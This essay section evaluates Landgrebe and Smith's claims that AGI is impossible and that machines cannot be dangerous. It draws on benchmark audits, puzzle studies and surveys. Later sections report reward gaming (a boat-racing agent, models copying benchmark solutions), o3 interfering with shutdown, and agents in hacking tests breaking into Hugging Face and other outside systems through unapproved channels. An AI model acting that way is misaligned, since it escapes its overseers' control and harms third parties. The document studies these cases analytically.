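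Landgrebe and Smith contrast these scores with those on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer problems, on which leading models scored only about 23% at its release. They caution that the problems are harder but still find the contrast "striking". The 23% was the score on the benchmark's public part, although they say it came from commercial code that is not public. The public part has 731 problems, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

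They leave out the later rise in scores. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the low score showed that models could not program without contaminated data, the rise may mean that they became better programmers or that the answers leaked. The evidence for leaks is mixed. In February OpenAI had found that contamination was much rarer than in the older benchmark and that no model could recite a complete solution. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

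OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation to use it. An automated review found 27.4% broken, and a review by five engineers per problem found 34.1%. Even at the lower figure, a model that passed 80.3% of the problems must have passed broken ones amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. This may be partly because some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The audit gives Landgrebe and Smith another reason to distrust scores, but it also means that they cannot use SWE-bench Pro as a reliable standard for judging the older benchmark.

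They also claim that AI-written code has high error rates and often causes outages, which they take as practical evidence that models fail to cope with new contexts. Their example is a series of outages at Amazon in March 2026. A few outages don't show how often such code fails, and in the same footnote they call language models "very effective and efficient" for programming if people review the output carefully.

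Landgrebe and Smith have better evidence about tests of knowledge. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues took multiple-choice questions, hid one of the wrong options and asked models to fill it in. On the widely used MMLU test, GPT-4 produced the exact missing option 57% of the time. Knowing a subject doesn't reveal which wrong answers an examiner chose, so the model had probably seen the test. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting such contamination works reliably in all conditions. They fairly infer that people can rarely rule contamination out, not that every high score is contaminated.

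They also criticise Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They quote *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, but their reference list instead gives an unrelated article on human thinking by another author named Singh. The study examined two million comparisons of 243 models and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

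The companies with the most models on the site also received the most data from it. Singh and colleagues trained a model on more of this data and raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the site. Their findings are a good reason to distrust the ranking of companies, but have little to do with whether machines can handle new problems, because the site measures which answers people like.

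Landgrebe and Smith attribute all these failures to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They concede that this does not support their main thesis, because a bad test of an ability cannot show that the ability is missing. In their view, the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but provide no evidence that it is impossible.

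### Reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi

For evidence that machines do fail on new material, they cite one paper about reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, gave such models four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes

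$$2^n - 1$$

moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight. One model solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. At around eight disks the models' success fell towards zero, and the first mistake typically came after about 40 moves. Giving them the method did not help.

In another puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Models mostly failed this with three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have been trained on few of them. Landgrebe and Smith predict this sort of failure.

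Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the chatbot Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the models had scored zero for not solving those cases. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though Lawsen admits running too few trials. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the unsolvable cases and the largest towers. They kept their conclusion because the models had gone wrong long before they ran out of space to write.

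In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so length was not the whole problem. It reliably solved river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

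The Tower of Hanoi is a strange choice for showing that models fail on unfamiliar material, because it is a standard exercise in programming courses. The models could state the method but could not carry it out for hundreds of steps without a mistake. If each move has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of 255 correct moves in a row is $0.99^{255}$, or about 8%.

Engineers can deal with slips of this kind. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate call to a language model for each move and repeated the call until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

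$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves. Small models were enough for their system to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. This shows that the failures on this puzzle came from unreliability, not novelty. It does not show that a model can organise a long task, because the designers had divided the task into steps themselves. The river puzzle remains better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith, but only about the models of early 2025.

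### Games that nobody has seen

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on constantly renewed tests, but they do not discuss ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark closest to such tests. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation described its plan for new interactive environments that would be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

The environments are simple visual games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. A player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, half of which the organisers use to test commercial models. Before the launch, the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

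A machine's score depends on how many actions it takes. If a typical successful person needed $h$ actions to complete a level and the machine needed $a$, then by the rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) it scores

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

for that level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, so it gains little from trying everything.

In March 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All three were measured on hidden games with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories.

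Newspapers compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% with that harness and Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing machines with people, because a person playing a game remembers the last few minutes without taking notes. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

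Some scepticism about OpenAI's figures is reasonable. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five published scores after the launch, though not always in its own favour, and that two Stanford researchers call rerunning tests until the score improves "benchmaxxing". A large gain on one test evidently need not mean an equal gain on others. Astra at first did no better than Sol on Artificial Analysis's broad index of ability. Within days, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Astra shared first place.

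ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life does not. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore call each game a logic system and say that success at it proves nothing about complex systems. Developers can also practise on the public games and invent similar ones, so a hidden game may be a new example of a familiar sort. These are good replies, but they change the prediction, which was about material absent from training, as these particular games were.

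By Scheler's standard, nobody passes ARC-AGI-3, because people also use trial and error, pressing the controls to see what happens. It would make more sense to ask how much trial and error a player needs. The score roughly measures this, and Astra scored better than most of the people the foundation tested.

### Mathematics without known answers

FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, tests a different kind of novelty. Mathematicians wrote its research-level problems for the benchmark, each with an answer that a computer can check and nobody is likely to guess. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, when the set had 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved all but one of them, a score of 98%, and Astra then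 solved the remaining problem.

The problems were never public, so a model is unlikely to have picked up their answers from the web. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, though Epoch withheld some. Landgrebe and Smith can also argue that the problems were new but the techniques for solving them were mostly in the literature, although the same is usually true of new mathematics.

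An unsolved problem has no answer that could have leaked into a model's training data, but it is hard to know whether a problem is unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists online. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about. Early in 2026 a team at Google DeepMind tried its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open. The model settled 13, eight by finding existing solutions and five with proofs that seemed to be new. The team thought these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, and warned that a model might reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone noticing.

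So a good part of what looked like discovery was retrieval, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but not all of it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had stayed open despite mathematicians' attempts to prove it since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, one can choose a set of closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. If the proof is correct and nobody had found it before, the answer was not in the training data.

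Mathematical proof still has fixed rules, and a model may try many approaches before one works. Scheler's definition would therefore exclude the result, along with most of the work of human mathematicians.

### Longer tasks and research

These tests consist of well-defined problems with clear right answers, while people's work often takes days and has no answer key. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure how long a task models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

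$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's figures were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In early 2026 it estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

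METR says its time-horizon figures above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few tasks of that length. In March 2026 it corrected an assumption that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. It also cautions that a 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any 12 hours of a person's job, because the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, unlike an employee who knows the project.

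Automatic scoring can also miss faults. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood. Later models write much better code, so the figures are out of date, but tests that check too little are still a problem, as the audit of SWE-bench Pro showed.

Time horizons are weak evidence of whether models meet Scheler's standard, since most of the tasks are of familiar kinds and a model can run its program, see an error and try again. They are more relevant to the other weakness, unreliability over many steps. In mid-2025 models could not complete a 255-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle without error. Less than a year later they succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a working day.

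Scientific research comes closer to what Scheler had in mind, because nobody can specify in advance what a good result will look like. In 2025, with the organisers' consent, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI system to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. Reviewers accepted one, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept most submissions, so acceptance was not a demanding test.

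In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published a harder trial, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

This is the best recent evidence for the critics, and it fits Cantwell Smith's critique at least as well as Landgrebe and Smith's. The agents could carry out the work but fell short in judging whether it amounted to a worthwhile result. But there were only two cases, and the judges had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have judged the agents' answers against their own. Human researchers often have papers rejected too. A fairer comparison would give graduate students the same questions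 and have the judges read the papers without knowing who wrote them.

### What AI researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those asked, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People sometimes cite this figure in favor of the philosophers, and it does support Cantwell Smith's view that more data and computing power would not be enough.

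The survey result does not support the claim that AGI is impossible, because the question did not ask about that. An earlier survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Many researchers apparently expect AGI to come from methods that nobody has yet developed.

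Both surveys predate all the 2026 scores, and the phrase "current approaches" is vague. Someone answering in 2024 might have taken it to mean training larger networks on more text. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning has produced much of the progress since then, and it could count either as an extension of those approaches or as one of the new ideas that respondents thought the field needed.

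## 2022–2026: whether machines without a will can be dangerous

In the title of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, Landgrebe and Smith claim that machines will neither take power nor be dangerous. Their case against AGI, which rests on the difficulty of modelling complex systems, does not establish either claim, because people of little intelligence have ruled countries and floods kill many people without having any. Landgrebe and Smith therefore make a second argument, about the will.

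### The argument from the will

The argument runs as follows:

1. Only something with a will can seek power.
2. A will belongs to living things, and nobody can model it mathematically.
3. Engineers can put into a machine only what they can model mathematically.
4. So no machine will ever have a will, and none will try to rule.

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, use this argument against Harris, a writer trained in neuroscience who had warned that a superintelligent machine might treat people "like ants". They also deny that a will could evolve in machines by itself, arguing that nobody can recreate the conditions of biological evolution or the early humans it worked on. The point about early humans seems irrelevant, because they accept that chimpanzees have a will, so wills are older than humans.

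Landgrebe and Smith understand a will as something conscious. The philosopher Anders Søgaard had imagined a machine with sensors that learns what words refer to. In their 2023 reply, Landgrebe and Smith objected that he was assuming the machine had a will "and therefore a consciousness". In *Where this is no will there is no way* (Thomson, 2023), an interview about their book, they say that AI is applied mathematics, which cannot want or intend anything, and that the will behind ChatGPT is that of the people who built it and the people who use it. According to a reader's summary of the book, a machine without a will also has no autonomy, so it could not plan to enslave humanity.

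The third line of the argument is the weak one. Landgrebe and Smith relaxed their requirement for a mathematical description in the case of car tyres, so the lack of one doesn't show that a machine could never acquire a will. Cantwell Smith's reason, that nothing is at stake for a machine, is better because it doesn't depend on what mathematicians can describe. Most people would agree that today's chatbots don't consciously want anything, but the more important question is whether that makes them safe.

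### Why the two claims are separate

In the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, the publisher lists systems more powerful than humans and systems able to "will" a takeover as two separate impossibilities. It is right to separate them, because either claim could be true if the other were false. A rat wants food and safety and works to get them, but it has nothing like general intelligence, and an engineer might conceivably build something similar. Conversely, one can imagine a machine that does any intellectual task as well as a person, and so counts as an AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, but sits idle until somebody gives it another task.

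If ruling takes both general intelligence and a will, machines cannot rule as long as they lack either one. Someone who thinks the argument about intelligence has failed therefore still has to answer the argument about the will. But the argument about the will is reassuring only if a machine without a will could not do the sorts of things people fear from a machine with one.

### Simon and the chimpanzees

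Jonathan Simon raised this problem in 2024, at the end of *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. He wrote that even if there is a limit on how well any computer can cope with a complex world, other computational intelligences might still outperform people on many "power-seeking tasks", and added in brackets, "just ask the chimpanzees".

Chimpanzees live in the same unpredictable world as people. They are stronger for their size and climb better, but people are much better at planning, cooperating in large groups and making tools, and as a result people decide how much forest the chimpanzees keep. Similarly, to gain power over people, a machine would need to be better than them at only a few things that bring power, such as making money, persuading people or breaking into computers.

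Landgrebe and Smith replied that Simon did not understand that seeking power requires a will. They misquoted his remark as "just as the chimpanzees" and so took chimpanzees to be his example of creatures that outperform people. They agreed that chimpanzees, like computers, outperform people at many tasks, but said that chimpanzees have a will and computers can never have one.

In Simon's sentence the chimpanzees are the losers, so this answer partly misses his point. The mistake doesn't affect the point about the will. But Landgrebe and Smith have already granted that computers can beat people at many tasks, and they don't explain why the tasks that bring power should be an exception. So their answer depends on the claim that a machine without a will would never use its abilities to gain power.

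### What a goal can do without a will

In the stronger sense of "seeking," only a creature that consciously wants something seeks it. In the weaker sense, a system seeks a result if it tends to choose whatever actions bring that result about. Nobody thinks Deep Blue wanted to beat the world chess champion, but it picked the moves that beat him. If power-seeking requires conscious wanting, the first line of the argument is true by definition, but it doesn't rule out a machine gaining power the way Deep Blue won at chess. If the weaker sense is enough, the first line is false.

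Machines can also do damage without seeking anything in either sense. In 2012 faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly call this an ordinary engineering failure, since machines have always broken down.

Systems that learn to pursue a goal can also go wrong without malfunctioning, by doing very well at something their makers didn't intend. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and steered its boat in circles to hit them. The boat repeatedly crashed and caught fire, and it never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more on average than human players.

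Some AI researchers think that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, because these things help with nearly everything else. Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A toy calculation shows how this could work without a will to live. Suppose a machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and reach any one of $k$ others. If its goal ranks all $k+1$ outcomes in a random order, the chance that it does best by staying on is

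$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With nine outcomes available to a machine that stays on, this is 90%. The calculation assumes that the machine always chooses what serves its goal best and that its goal is random. Developers don't pick goals at random, and trained systems often choose badly.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote the Quillette article, says the argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He takes Darwinian selection more seriously as a possible source of selfish machines, because it acts on software as well as living things. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for dominance and self-preservation. They answer that developers select systems much as farmers breed animals, and can favour docile ones. They agree with Hendrycks that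 systems which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. On their view, AI lacks a drive for power because of how people now make it, and this could change, whereas Landgrebe and Smith think the lack is permanent.

A 2025 experiment suggests that machines sometimes avoid being switched off, though not necessarily from anything like a wish to survive. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. An animal that feared death would hardly change its behaviour so much because of one sentence. The simplest explanation is that training had rewarded o3 for finishing tasks and getting round obstacles, and the shutdown was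 an obstacle. Even so, o3 disobeyed a direct instruction in the 7 runs where it still interfered.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

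At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that the company had misconfigured these tests. In some of these cases, the models may therefore have mistaken real systems for part of the test. This explanation is less convincing for the Hugging Face incident, because METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

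The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that a machine can do harm nobody asked for without having a will. The agents had a task and a score, and breaking into another company looked like a way to learn about the score. Neither METR's account nor OpenAI's requires that any agent consciously wanted anything. The attack also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the will at work in AI is that of its makers and users. People at OpenAI decided to run the test, but nobody there decided to attack Hugging Face, and the attack was not simply a fault that somebody had built in.

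Landgrebe and Smith could say, as they did in their 2024 reply to Schulz and Hastings, that an engineered system doesn't always behave as its makers intend. That is true of a car whose brakes fail, but the car doesn't pass the problem on to hundreds of other cars or work with them towards a destination. The agents' behaviour was organised, and organised behaviour by many agents is part of why people worry about machines and power.

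The break-ins do not show anything like machines ruling people. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and the agents gained no lasting control over the company or anyone else. About 500 agents did not join. All the agents were taking a hacking test, so they were doing the kind of thing they had been set to do, but against a target outside the test. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, its staff moved to contain the agents, and in August the company said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. People were still in charge, although OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find out that its own agents were responsible.

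Newer models have not behaved better in this respect. TNW reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks had no real victims, and the safeguards are meant to prevent them. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, later reported that OpenAI had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

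Landgrebe and Smith finished *Why machines will still not rule the world* after these reports, but they do not mention the break-ins. They call it hyperbole to fear that "evil, hyperintelligent AI systems" will "switch off" mankind. The agents at Hugging Face were neither evil nor hyperintelligent, so the incident does not contradict what they wrote. But it suggests that they chose the version of the fear that is easiest to dismiss. A more modest fear is that people will give capable systems goals and access to computers, and that the systems will do serious damage in pursuing those goals. The argument from the will gives no reason to reject this fear.

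Landgrebe and Smith think AI can do harm. Their chapter on Harris lists surveillance by companies and governments, systems that manipulate what people see and want, and social credit schemes that reward political conformity. In all three, people use machines against other people, so "without fear" means without fear of the machines themselves. The distinction between harm by machines and harm by the people using them is harder to draw after July 2026, because nobody used the agents against Hugging Face.

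### Fjelland's other way of ruling

Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible and that robots will not have a will of their own, but he rejects the book's title in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*. He had written about what computers lack in 2020, and in 2024 he turned to their effects on the people who use them.

Fjelland starts from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". In the play, robots replace human workers and then revolt, and one of the cleverest announces, "I wish to be the master of others." Fjelland doesn't expect a revolt. He is more interested in the factory managers, who, surrounded by robots and about to die, realise that they were too busy making and selling robots to enjoy their lives. He thinks Čapek saw that technology changes people but missed the more important change, the loss of skills and knowledge.

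He gives two reasons for saying that machines could rule without intelligence, though he warns readers not to take "rule" literally. One is that influential people in Silicon Valley believe technology develops inevitably. His example is Kevin Kelly, the first editor of *Wired*, who has written that the progression of technologies is inevitable and that people have a moral obligation to increase technology. People who think they have no choice are unlikely to make one, so machines can come to rule in this sense without wanting anything. This reason concerns ideas about technology rather than computers themselves, and people can reject those ideas.

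The other reason is that people lose skills they don't practise, which he calls the degeneration effect. He takes his main cases from the writer Nicholas Carr. On a flight from Newark to Buffalo, the autopilot disengaged because the plane was close to stalling. The captain pulled the controls back when he should have pushed them forward, and everyone on board died. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on its way from Bermuda to Boston after its satellite antenna failed and the crew trusted a false position for more than thirty hours.

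These cases are weak evidence that automation destroys skill. The plane crashed in 2009, not in 1989 as Fjelland writes. American investigators blamed the captain's response, but he had failed several flying tests earlier in his career, so he may never have fully mastered the skill. The ship's officers could have checked their position by other means and didn't, so their failure was misplaced trust rather than lost ability. Fjelland adds that students who let a chatbot write for them won't learn to think a subject through, because people learn by working at something, as they learn mathematics by doing exercises. That is plausible, and researchers have since tested it.

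In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith conceded part of the point. They said that a generation ago every driver could navigate by map, that people are rapidly losing the skill, and that technology can make its users stupid. A few lines later, without reconciling the two statements, they wrote that people "do not become any more stupid" when they change one habit for another, such as the rosary for the iPhone. Their main answer was that their book is about whether people can create intelligence, and that assessing the effects of technology is a job for sociologists. That defends the book's argument but not its subtitle, which tells readers not to be afraid. Fjelland suggested changing the title and removing the subtitle and the last page.

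### Whether people lose skills

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had begun using such a system at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

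| Colonoscopies | Patients | Share in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points, about a fifth, and a drop that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. This is roughly what Fjelland would predict. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, and the table shows that the clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the system was off, which would be just as bad for patients but probably easier to correct.

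AI clearly helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined 21 randomised trials in 2023 and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.0% of patients with AI, against 35.9% without it. A clinic could therefore find more adenomas than before and still have doctors who would do worse if the system broke down.

Pilots have worked with automation for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automatic systems turned off. The pilots were a little rusty but could still fly by hand, and they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display. This fits Fjelland's worry better than the crash he cited. A person overseeing an automatic system mostly needs to understand what is going on, and according to this small study, that understanding fades first.

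Whether a chatbot harms learning seems to depend a great deal on its design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two chatbots with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students studying mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but 17% worse in a later exam without chatbots. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers, and did not hand over the answer, did 127% better in practice but only about as well as the book-and-notes group in the exam. The ordinary chatbot therefore did the harm Fjelland described, and the version with hints avoided it.

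The quality of professional Go players' decisions had changed little for decades but improved markedly after AlphaGo. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found this by analysing 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong program to judge each one. The players also made more moves that nobody had played before. They study with programs that show them how good each move is but have to compete without them, so they keep practising the skill. Doctors who work with AI every day don't have to work without it unless their hospital requires it.
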